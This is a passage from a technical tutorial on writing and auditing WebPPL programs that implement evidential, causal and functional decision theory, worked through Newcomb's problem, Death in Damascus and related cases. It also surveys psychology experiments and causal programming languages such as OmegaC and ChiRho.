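Here the agent is unsure about the chances and gives equal probability to two hypotheses. Under the first, one-boxing and a full box each have a chance of 0.9, and under the second, each has a chance of 0.1. The two events are independent given either hypothesis. But one-boxing is evidence for the first hypothesis, raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.9, so the probability of a full box given one-boxing is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Given two-boxing, it is 0.18. Conditioning on the choice therefore gives scores of 8.2 for one-boxing and 2.8 for two-boxing, even if the choice is an intervention. A programmer could create this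 problem by estimating the action prior and the frequency of full boxes from the same uncertain data, which gives the draw a parent, `rate`.

Stern's remedy is to compute the expected utility of do(a) separately under each causal hypothesis, then average the results, weighted by the agent's degree of belief in each hypothesis. The action can no longer serve as evidence about the hypotheses, so the scores return to 5 and 6. Schwarz argues that the `do` is now unnecessary. If one hypothesis is that the box is full and the other that it's empty, two-boxing is worth 1 more under each, and conditioning on the ordinary act gives the same result as intervening. Without the `do`, Stern's proposal is the theory of Lewis and Skyrms, and the inner query computes that theory's formula.

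According to Schwarz, the nested program is causal because `sampleState()` draws the hidden state without using the action, however one interprets the outer draw. His textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision* explains that both EDT and CDT can multiply the utility of each outcome by the unconditional probability of its state, but EDT requires the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts, while CDT requires them to be causally independent. With a real predictor, the contents of the box meet CDT's requirement but not EDT's. Schwarz's test is more useful for auditing a program than Meek and Glymour's, because it concerns a line of code that changes the scores.

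### Evidence about the future

An action that comes from a parentless draw can still receive an evidential score if the inner query conditions on something the action affects. Stern has an example in his guide to exotic choice, his term for decisions in which the agent has evidence about the outcome of its choice. A burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door. A reliable crystal ball shows you that your door will be down tomorrow. You could kick it down yourself now, which would hurt your foot. Say the pain costs 1 and a burglary costs 10:

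```
var scoreDoor = function(option) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var burgled = flip(0.001);
    var kicked = (option === 'kick');
    var down = burgled || kicked;
    condition(down);
    return (burgled ? -10 : 0) - (kicked ? 1 : 0);
  }));
};
```

If you kick the door, the `condition` line removes no runs and the score is −1.01. If you don't, only runs with a burglar remain and the score is −10. The program therefore kicks the door, whereas CDT recommends leaving it alone because kicking has no effect on the burglar.

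Stern's solution is to treat the evidence as an intervention too, which in the code means setting `down` to true instead of conditioning on it. The burglary then keeps its probability of 1 in 1,000, and leaving the door alone scores −0.01. He suggests that a genuine choice must be independent of whatever the agent already has evidence about, and connects this with the views of Levi and Spohn. He acknowledges the drawback that this abandons the usual Bayesian rule of conditioning on exactly what one has learned, which might be the start of a new argument against CDT.

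The same problem can arise without crystal balls. Stern describes a smoker who knows that his lungs are already black but uses a statistical model that has a variable only for their later state. To enter what he knows, he has to condition on a variable downstream of his choice.

### When the agent's expectation changes its choice

A causal agent's expectations about itself don't affect its choice in the two-box problem, but they do in Death in Damascus. To simplify the numbers, suppose that travel is free, survival is worth 10, and Death forecasts the traveller's destination correctly 90 percent of the time. The program takes the traveller's own expectation as an argument:

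```
var travel = function(expectAleppo) {
  var score = function(option) {
    return expectation(Infer(function() {
      var goes = flip(expectAleppo) ? 'Aleppo' : 'Damascus';
      var other = (goes === 'Aleppo') ? 'Damascus' : 'Aleppo';
      var death = flip(0.9) ? goes : other;
      return (death === option) ? 0 : 10;
    }));
  };
  return Infer(function() {
    var place = uniformDraw(['Aleppo', 'Damascus']);
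    factor(alpha * score(place));
    return place;
  });
};
```

The candidate place doesn't affect where Death goes, so the scores are CDT's. If the traveller expects to choose Aleppo with probability 0.3, Death is there with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. Going to Aleppo is then worth 6.6 and staying in Damascus 3.4. With `alpha` at 1:

| Expected probability of choosing Aleppo | Score for Aleppo | Score for Damascus | Probability that the program returns Aleppo |
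|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.9997 |
| 0.3 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.0003 |

Levi denies that option probabilities have this kind of use. He could reply that the traveller needs only a probability for Death's location, not for its own choice. But if the traveller knows that Death is right 90 percent of the time, each probability determines the other. If p is the probability that the traveller chooses Aleppo, the probability that Death is there is 0.1 + 0.8p, so a traveller who gives Death a 0.34 probability of being in Aleppo must give itself a 0.3 probability of going there. An evidential agent doesn't have this problem. As long as it gives itself some chance of choosing each place, it scores both at 1, since it expects to survive one time in ten wherever it goes.

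If the traveller notices what the program recommends and uses that as its new expectation, the probability of Aleppo goes from 0.3 to 0.96, then to 0.0006, then to 0.9997, and keeps swinging. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same loop for a perfect predictor. They say a causal agent can escape by holding on to a false belief about where it will go, by deliberating until Death arrives, by giving up after some number of rounds, or by using random numbers to reach a belief that doesn't change on reflection.

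Suppose the agent simulates itself to a fixed depth, Death's forecast comes from a nested copy of the agent, still with a 10 percent error, and the innermost forecast is a coin flip. With free travel, the coin flip keeps both scores at 5 at every depth. If the journey costs 1, the agent goes to Aleppo with probability 0.27 at depth 0, 0.94 at depth 1, 0.0003 at depth 2 and 0.999 at depth 3. From depth 1 on, the agent very likely flees if the depth limit is odd and stays if it's even. A programmer who tests only one of these depths would see a confident agent and not notice that its choice depends on the depth limit.

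A smaller `alpha` stops the swinging. When travel is free, the expectation settles at 0.5 if `alpha` is below 0.25. With `alpha` at 1, the swinging also stops if the expectation moves only a tenth of the way towards each new recommendation. Joyce's procedure for causal agents, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, ends where the agent is indifferent between all the actions it gives a positive probability. An action prior must meet the same condition to match the program's output. When the journey costs 1, the condition holds if the traveller goes to Aleppo with probability 0.4375, which gives each place a score of 4.5.

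Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this doesn't save CDT, because the agent still acts as though it had at least an even chance of survival. With free travel, a traveller who expects to choose Aleppo with probability 0.3 assigns a value of 6.6 to going there and 5 to tossing a coin that Death can't foresee. The traveller therefore rejects even a free coin, although on average the coin is really worth 5 and going to Aleppo is worth 1.

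A programmer met the same difficulty when implementing several decision theories in Python, and reports in the forum post *Implementing Decision Theory* that CDT and EDT "aren't well defined" because their behaviour depends on a prior over what that behaviour will be. Yudkowsky and Soares had already mentioned this, but the programmer did not fully grasp the point until the code needed a prior. The programmer came to see decision theory as a search for fixpoints, or solutions to an equation that contains itself, such as the 0.5 in this example.

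*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes a weaker thesis than Levi's, that full information about an agent and its situation may not always be enough to predict a free choice, even if the agent doesn't choose at random. One kind of prediction fails for a traveller who always takes the higher score. If the traveller believes a forecast above 0.5 for Aleppo, it goes to Damascus, and if it believes one below 0.5, it goes to Aleppo, so no definite forecast that it believes can come true. An observer who keeps the forecast secret can still be right.

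Feedback can also build up over time if an agent learns from records of its own behaviour. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) models a decision maker with a mistaken causal model who learns from data on her own earlier choices. Her choices can create a correlation between two variables, which she then misreads as causation. A programmer who keeps re-estimating `transition` from an agent's logs risks the same mistake.

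### Actions with probability zero

EDT depends on the agent's prior in a different way, because an agent can't condition on an action to which it gives probability 0. The definition of EDT that Yudkowsky and Soares use leaves such actions out. They cite Spohn for the observation that extreme priors can therefore make an evidential agent do anything. For example, if it must choose between $1 and $100 and is certain that it will take the $1, it takes the $1.

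In program (b), an action has no score if the world model gives it zero probability. If the outer draw gives it zero probability, the program never tries it, however high its CDT or EDT score would be. A uniform outer draw prevents the second problem.

The usual defence of EDT is that nobody is certain what they will do, if only because a cosmic ray might strike the brain. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a problem in which an agent chooses between 1 dollar and 100 dollars, but a cosmic ray occasionally makes it do the opposite of what it would have done. An agent that has been hit must pay 1,000 dollars for a medical check-up. Suppose the chance of a hit is 1 in 1,000. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to intend either choice, EDT scores taking the 100 dollars at 99 and taking the 1 dollar at 0, as CDT does. But if the agent is almost sure that it intends to take the 1 dollar, taking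 the 100 dollars would mean that a ray had probably hit it. It therefore takes the 1 dollar if it puts the chance of intending to take the 100 dollars below about 0.9 percent, which makes that low expectation correct.

In the cosmic ray problem, CDT takes the 100 dollars whatever it expects itself to do, while EDT's choice depends on its prior. This reverses their roles in Death in Damascus. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that the tickle defence can be seen as a way of building a prior that gives one-boxing probability 0.

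### Whether people treat their choices as interventions

Programmers often use these programs to model people, so it matters how people reason about their own choices. *Seeing Versus Doing* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2005) reports four learning experiments in which people made different predictions depending on whether they thought an event had merely been observed or had been deliberately produced by someone. Although the participants had learned only from observation, their predictions were sensitive to both the causal structure and the strength of the relationships.

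Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, extended this idea to decisions. They proposed that choosing is an intervention, so the chooser can learn nothing from a choice about the usual causes of the action. *Causal beliefs about depression in different cultural groups* describes the theory as saying that people retrieve a causal model of the situation, use it to simulate the outcomes of possible actions, compare the results and pick the best action. These steps closely match those of the standard nested program.

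*Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions* (Hagmayer and Sloman, 2009) reports four experiments testing the theory. In the first two, participants based their choices on causal structure rather than statistical association. In the other two, they treated choices and interventions similarly. These results favour program (a) over program (b) as a model of people. But the paper also discusses limits to causal decision-making and faulty inferences, such as self-deception, in which people may choose an action because of what it seems to show about them.

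A follow-up, *Causal reasoning in decision making* (Saito and Shimazaki, 2010), supports part of this picture. Participants were given a model in which two events share a common cause, and estimated probabilities after a deliberate choice, an intervention or an observation. Their estimates after a choice resembled those after an intervention, but didn't reflect differences in the base rate. In a second experiment, which varied the strength of the causal links, participants neglected the common cause.

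Program (a) responds to base rates. If the share of the population disposed to one-box rises from 50 to 80 percent, the program's probability of a full box rises to 0.8, whatever the candidate action. A modeller who wants to match people's stated estimates might therefore need to change `sampleState` even if the program treats choices correctly. The result also fits poorly with Waldmann and Hagmayer's finding that people are sensitive to the strength of causal relationships.

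Newcomb's problem seems a harder case for the theory, because many people one-box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews the earlier evidence. Of 652 *Scientific American* readers who wrote in about the problem in the 1970s, 74 percent said they would one-box. So did 17 of the 19 participants in a 1979 experiment, and 65 percent of the 40 participants in a 1992 experiment in which the predictor was a computer program.

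However, some of these people may have thought that their choice could affect the earlier prediction. A causal agent with that belief would also one-box, as program (e) does. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two new studies. Most participants one-boxed in the first, but most two-boxed in the second, which did more to rule out backward causation. These results fit the idea that people treat their choices as interventions but sometimes have an unexpected causal model.

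The two-boxers in the same study didn't separate what they would choose from what they would like to learn they had chosen, which causal decision theory doesn't predict. A causal decision theorist who takes both boxes should still be pleased to learn of having taken only one, since that would mean the opaque box was probably full. The two-boxers may have been confused about the question, but their answers also fit someone who doesn't really believe in the predictor and treats the box's contents as a coin flip unconnected to the choice. In that model, two-boxing scores higher under EDT as well as CDT, so learning that one had taken both boxes would also be better news.

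## Testing a program and writing the intended decision theory explicitly

A program that takes both boxes 73 percent of the time may be a causal agent, or its model may not include a predictor. Its choices look the same either way, so an auditor has to edit the code and see what changes. The checks below need only small edits.

### Scores and hidden states

The first thing to check is the `factor` line in the outer query. In a standard nested program, this line multiplies `alpha` by an average from an inner query, and each action has exactly one such average. Returning the average along with the action shows whether this is true. Program (d) fails because one-boxing scores 10 in some runs and 0 in others. Program (c) has no average to return. Neither program follows EDT, CDT or FDT, so there is no point in testing them further until someone rewrites them.

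If a program gives each action one score, you can test it by copying the inner query, changing the copy's last line to return the hidden state instead of the payoff, and running the copy for each action. In the two-box problem, this gives the probability that the box is full. That probability is 0.5 after either action in program (a), but in program (b) it is 0.9 after one-boxing and 0.1 after two-boxing.

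If the probability doesn't vary with the action, the inner query isn't using a correlation between the action and the box, possibly because there is none. To check, one can run the world model without the agent, using the model's own line for the action, and condition on each action in turn. Program (a)'s world model gives 0.9 and 0.1, so the program is causal, because it leaves out a correlation that its own model contains. If the world model gives the same probability for both actions, as it does when a separate coin fills the box, EDT and CDT agree, and the program's two-boxing isn't evidence for either.

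### Overwriting the line that sets the action

If the probability does vary, the next step is to find out whether the action changes what is in the box or only indicates it. *Patterns of inference*, a textbook chapter with examples in Church, gives tests for statistical and causal dependence. The first is to condition on different values of one variable and see whether the distribution of the other changes. The second is to edit the program to fix one variable's value, regardless of its former causes, and see whether the other changes.

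In the chapter's medical example, forcing a patient to have a cold makes a cough more likely, but forcing a cough doesn't change the probability of a cold, just as hosing the grass doesn't change the probability of rain.

In program (b), the line to edit is `var simulated = drawAction(disposition)`. Replacing the function call with `option` makes the `condition` that follows always true. The scores change from 9 and 2 to 5 and 6, so the original program used the action as evidence and implements EDT. Program (e) has no such line in its inner query because `option` is already a constant there, so its scores stay at 9 and 2.

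A correlation can also be partly causal. A tutorial from the organisation Basis, *Causal probabilistic programming without tears*, models stress, smoking and cancer. Half the population is stressed, stressed people smoke more, and both stress and smoking raise the risk of cancer. Among smokers 71 percent get cancer, against 24 percent of non-smokers. When an intervention determines who smokes, 50 percent of those made to smoke get cancer, against 45 percent of those made to abstain. If smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer −10, EDT scores smoking at −6.1 and abstaining at −2.4, while CDT scores them at −4 and −4.5. EDT therefore recommends abstaining and CDT recommends smoking, although smoking raises the risk of cancer in both calculations.

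Constraints need more care, because overwriting the action in program (f) leaves the scores at 10 and 1. *Patterns of inference* explains that two independent draws remain causally independent even when a program conditions on their being equal. To respect that in program (f), apply the constraint to the action as originally drawn and use the candidate only in the payoff:

```
var action = uniformDraw(actions);
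var forecast = uniformDraw(actions);
condition(forecast === action);
return payoff(forecast, option);
```

The scores are now 5 and 6 instead of 10 and 1, so program (f) follows EDT too.

### Tracing the value that a predictor receives

When overwriting makes no difference, as in program (e), the next step is to list every function that receives the candidate and find out what each one represents. If it represents an event after the act, the program is an ordinary causal agent. If it represents a predictor who has evaluated the decision function, the program is an FDT agent. If it represents a parasite or a gene, the code treats a correlation as an effect. The scores don't distinguish these cases, so the tester has to rely on the comments, the variable names or the programmer.

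The opposite mistake is a predictor that samples its own value when it should share the agent's. A programmer can detect this by returning the forecast and the action from the same query and measuring how often they match, separately for each action. If the two come from separate calls to an agent that two-boxes 95 percent of the time, the forecast will be correct in about 95 percent of the runs where the agent two-boxes and 5 percent of the runs where it one-boxes. If they share one stored value, the forecast will always be correct.

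### Changing alpha and the action prior

Run the program at several values of `alpha` and take the logarithm of the odds of one-boxing. If the program averages utility before weighting the action, the result is a straight line:

```
log( P(one-box) / P(two-box) )  =  log( prior odds )  +  alpha × ( EU(one-box) − EU(two-box) )
```

With a uniform action prior, dividing the log odds by `alpha` gives −1 for program (a) and 7 for program (b) at every setting. For programs (c) and (d), it gives 6.8 when `alpha` is 0.1, 3.3 at 0.5, 1.2 at 1 and −0.6 at 5. As `alpha` increases, the result falls from near 7, the difference between the average payoffs of 9 and 2, towards −1, the difference between the best payoffs of 10 and 11. A result that changes with `alpha` usually means that the program exponentiates utility before averaging, although an agent that simulates itself can also produce one, because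 `alpha` then affects its forecasts. Small values of `alpha` work best, since large ones push the probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that rounding hides the difference.

Every test should include a run with `alpha` at 0, where utilities have no effect and the program should return the action prior exactly as written. In this run, program (h) returns two-boxing with probability 0.74 despite its uniform draw, because of the constraint in its outer query. The run can also distinguish programs that otherwise look alike. If program (a) had an action prior of 0.9 for one-boxing, it would one-box with probability 0.768 when `alpha` is 1, the same as program (c) to three decimals. With `alpha` at 0, program (a) would return 0.9, while program (c) returns 0.5.

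The final test changes the action prior from even odds to nine to one. The log odds should shift by log 9, or 2.2, and the inner scores should stay the same. If the scores change, the agent's expectation about its own choice is affecting its forecast. When this happens, a causal agent still prefers two-boxing by 1 in the two-box problem, but its choice can reverse in Death in Damascus.

### The two-box programs compared

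Each pair of numbers in this table lists one-boxing first and two-boxing second, with `alpha` set to 1. The overwritten scores for programs (f) and (g) are computed with the constraint still on the action as drawn. The overwritten scores for the policy search come from drawing a policy uniformly, computing the forecast from it, and then overwriting only the act.

| Program | Probability of a full box | Scores | Scores with the act overwritten | Probability of one-boxing | Diagnosis |
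|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box filled by a separate coin | 0.5, 0.5 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 | 0.269 | No predictor in the model, so the theories agree |
| (a) Disposition redrawn | 0.5, 0.5 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 | 0.269 | CDT |
| (b) Condition on the action | 0.9, 0.1 | 9, 2 | 5, 6 | 0.999 | EDT |
| (c) Single query | No inner query | None | None | 0.768 | No standard theory: exponentiates before averaging |
| (d) Disposition in the outer query | Varies between runs | 10 or 0, 11 or 1 | None | 0.768 | Same fault as (c) |
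| (e) Forecast computed from the candidate | 0.9, 0.1 | 9, 2 | 9, 2 | 0.999 | FDT if the candidate is the function's output, otherwise CDT with a false arrow |
| Agent that simulates itself | 0.269, 0.269 | 2.69, 3.69 | 2.69, 3.69 | 0.269 | CDT |
| Policy search | 0.9, 0.1 | 9, 2 | 5, 6 | 0.999 | FDT |
| (f) Forecast must equal action | 1, 0 | 10, 1 | 5, 6 | 0.9999 | EDT |
| (g) Soft constraint in the inner query | 0.69, 0.03 | 6.92, 1.27 | 2, 3 | Above 0.99 | EDT |
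| (h) Soft constraint in the outer query | 0.2, 0.2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 0.114 | CDT's scores with an altered action prior |

### One world model with three scoring functions

WebPPL has no `do` operator, so a programmer intervenes by editing the line that sets a variable. Keeping an edited copy of the model for each candidate invites mistakes. A safer way is to write the model once and let it accept replacements for the lines that matter:

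```
var world = function(edit) {
  var output = edit.output || uniformDraw(actions);
  var forecast = predict(output);
  var action = edit.action || output;
  return { action: action, payoff: payoff(forecast, action) };
};
```

Here `output` is what the agent's decision function returns, and `action` is the physical act. The `||` operator uses the replacement if there is one and otherwise runs the usual code. Each theory then has its own scoring function:

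```
var scoreEDT = function(option) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var run = world({});
    condition(run.action === option);
    return run.payoff;
  }));
};

var scoreCDT = function(option) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    return world({ action: option }).payoff;
  }));
};

var scoreFDT = function(option) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    return world({ output: option }).payoff;
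  }));
};
```

`scoreEDT` leaves the model unchanged and keeps the runs that contain the candidate action. `scoreCDT` overwrites the act after the predictor has made its forecast. `scoreFDT` overwrites the output, which changes both the forecast and the act. `choose` can use any of the three.

EDT and FDT give the same scores in this world, so one more test problem is needed to tell them apart. The kitten problem with a parasite will do if it has the same payoffs, with good health worth 10 and petting worth 1. In that version of `world`, a disposition comes first, the output follows it nine times in ten, and the payoff depends on the disposition instead of a forecast:

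```
var disposition = uniformDraw(actions);
var output = edit.output || drawAction(disposition);
var action = edit.action || output;
return { action: action, payoff: payoff(disposition, action) };
```

Now "opaque only" means leaving the kitten alone, and "both" means petting it. The three scoring functions need no changes:

| Scoring function | Predictor: one-box, two-box | Parasite: leave the kitten, pet it |
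|---|---|---|
| `scoreEDT` | 9, 2 | 9, 2 |
| `scoreCDT` | 5, 6 | 5, 6 |
| `scoreFDT` | 9, 2 | 5, 6 |

No two rows are the same, so running both problems checks that the code implements the intended theory. *Implementing Decision Theory* also kept the problems separate from the theories. It used a small language for describing dilemmas, which its programmer expected to extend for almost every new problem, but the language stayed very small.

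### Languages with a do operator

Some languages let the programmer write the model once and state the intervention separately. Tavares, Koppel and colleagues (2021), in *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models*, present one called OmegaC. With the variables of the two-box model at the top level and `pay` for the payoff, the three scores for a candidate `a` are the averages of:

```
EDT:  pay | (action == a)
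CDT:  pay | do(action → a)
FDT:  pay | do(output → a)
```

The expression `pay | do(action → a)` means the value `pay` would have had if the program had defined `action` as `a`. Most languages can't compute this afterwards because they have already computed `pay` from the old `action` and kept only the result. OmegaC uses lazy evaluation. It stores each variable's defining expression, along with the definitions in scope at that point, and computes a value only on request. A `do` copies these stored definitions and replaces the chosen variable's definition everywhere, including in the definitions stored with other variables.

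In one of the paper's examples, x is 0 and y is x + 1. The expression `y + (y | do(x → -1))` equals 1, because the first y is 1 and the second, recomputed with x set to −1, is 0. Tavares and colleagues prove that a programmer couldn't define the `do` operator as shorthand for code in the rest of the language.

A random variable in OmegaC is a function of a single hidden value, ω, which determines every chance event in the program. Conditioning rules out the values of ω for which the evidence is false. Intervening changes the function but keeps ω, so the imagined world uses the same random draws as the real one. Tavares and colleagues illustrate this with a player who picks 1 and wins if a random number from 0 to 6 is within 1 of the pick. The player loses, which leaves 3, 4, 5 and 6 as possible numbers. Picking 4 would have won in three of those four cases. Without the evidence of the loss,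 4 wins in three cases out of seven.

The order of the two operators matters, and it removes the ambiguity about what an intervention means in program (f):

```
(pay | do(action → a)) | (forecast == action)      scores 5 and 6
(pay | (forecast == action)) | do(action → a)      scores 10 and 1
```

In the first line, the constraint applies to the action as drawn. In the second, the `do` also replaces the action inside the constraint. Tavares and colleagues use the order in the first line for counterfactuals because the intervention shouldn't alter the evidence.

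OmegaC can also overwrite a variable that holds a function, so `do` can replace an agent's decision function wherever the program calls it by that name. `do` would not change a separately written copy in the predictor, which is the problem Nesov described. It also can't change a variable that exists only inside a function, so the programmer has to expose that variable first, as `edit` does above.

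Anyone translating a model between OmegaC and WebPPL should check every repeated draw. In OmegaC, two variables defined as the same fair coin share one outcome unless the programmer marks them as independent with `~`. In WebPPL, each call to `flip` is an independent draw, so using the same outcome twice requires storing the result. A line-by-line translation can therefore add or remove a correlation between a predictor and the agent.

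Pyro, a probabilistic programming language based on Python, gives each random draw a name. Its `do` fixes the value of a named draw as if the programmer had typed it in, and adds a fresh draw with the same name that doesn't affect anything else. The fresh draw represents what the agent would have done without the intervention, and a program can condition on it. In the disposition model, doing so gives the same result as overwriting the action at run time did in the policy search. Natural one-boxers and natural two-boxers both get 1 more by taking both boxes. By contrast, a variable fixed with TensorFlow's *oryx.core.ppl.intervene* is no longer random, so a program has no natural choice to condition on.

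In its *Design Notes* for ChiRho, an extension of Pyro, Basis calls Pyro's `do` too limited to be convenient for most causal problems. ChiRho lets programmers write a model with no causal meaning in mind and add interventions later. This is convenient but risky for agent programs, because the intervention operator will overwrite the action in program (e) and return 9 and 2 without checking whether the choice really affects the forecast.

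In *Typed Abstractions for Causal Probabilistic Programming*, Wang, Stein and colleagues rebuild the core of ChiRho in Haskell. They point out that a causal program must expose more of its structure than a probabilistic one, because probabilities alone don't determine what an intervention would do. In their version, the programmer uses the model's type signature, a short declaration at the top, to list where interventions are allowed. An auditor could check there whether the model allows interventions on the act, on the decision function's output, or on both.

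### An observer who infers how an agent decides

In the causal agent's model, the coin that determines whether the box is full is independent of the agent's choice, but an observer should still treat that choice as evidence about the box. If a predictor is right 90 percent of the time after either choice, an observer who sees the agent one-box should assign a probability of 0.9 to the box being full. The agent can consistently use the same probability of a full box for both actions, because it is comparing what its actions would cause, while the observer is estimating what is already in the box.

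A choice is also evidence about how the agent decides. The query below starts with even odds between an evidential and a causal chooser, both with `alpha` at 1. The `observe` line multiplies a run's weight by the probability that the chooser would one-box:

```
Infer(function() {
  var evidential = flip(0.5);
  observe(choose(evidential ? scoreEDT : scoreCDT), 'opaque only');
  return evidential;
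});
```

The evidential chooser one-boxes with probability 0.999 and the causal one with probability 0.269, so after one observed one-boxing the query returns a probability of 0.999/(0.999 + 0.269), or 0.79, for the evidential chooser. A second one-boxing raises this to 0.93. If the first observation had been a two-boxing, the causal chooser would have had probability 0.999, because the evidential one almost never two-boxes.

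Suppose the observer also considers a functional chooser and starts with equal probabilities on all three. After seeing the agent one-box, the observer assigns 0.44 each to the evidential and functional choosers and 0.12 to the causal one. Further rounds with the same predictor will not distinguish the evidential chooser from the functional one. If the observer then sees the agent pet a kitten in the parasite problem, the probability of the functional chooser rises to 0.79, that of the causal chooser rises to 0.21, and that of the evidential chooser falls to about 0.001.

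Many models that infer preferences from behaviour allow only one decision procedure. Suppose an observer assumes that the agent uses CDT and infers w, the value the agent places on the visible prize. The contents of the opaque box add the same amount to the scores of both options, so they can't explain a preference for one-boxing. The log odds of one-boxing are −`alpha` × w. An agent that one-boxes 999 times in 1,000 therefore appears to value the visible prize at about −7, when it really values it at 1.

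Because of this mistake, the observer also mispredicts other choices. If someone offers the agent only the visible prize, the observer expects it to accept about one time in a thousand, but it will accept 73 percent of the time. Allowing an uneven action prior doesn't fix the model, because the observer can then explain the same behaviour as a very strong habit of one-boxing.

Varying the predictor's accuracy exposes the error. These are the probabilities of one-boxing for three possible agents:

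| Predictor's accuracy | Evidential, w = 1 | Causal, w = 1 | Causal, w = −7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.999 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.27 | 0.999 |

With data from only the last row, the observer can't distinguish an evidential agent from a causal agent that hates the visible prize, but data from the other two rows distinguishes them.

A wrong assumption about how people choose also affects predictions about new policies. In one example, Tavares and colleagues simulate people who plan their moves between three islands according to their own rewards. The program conditions on an invented record of migration to update the distribution over those rewards, then intervenes on the map to add a barrier. It is right to condition on the moves, because they are evidence about the rewards, and to intervene on the map, because the barrier is a proposed change. But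 if people don't plan in the way the model assumes, the inferred rewards will be distorted to fit their moves, and this will introduce errors into the forecast of the barrier's effect.
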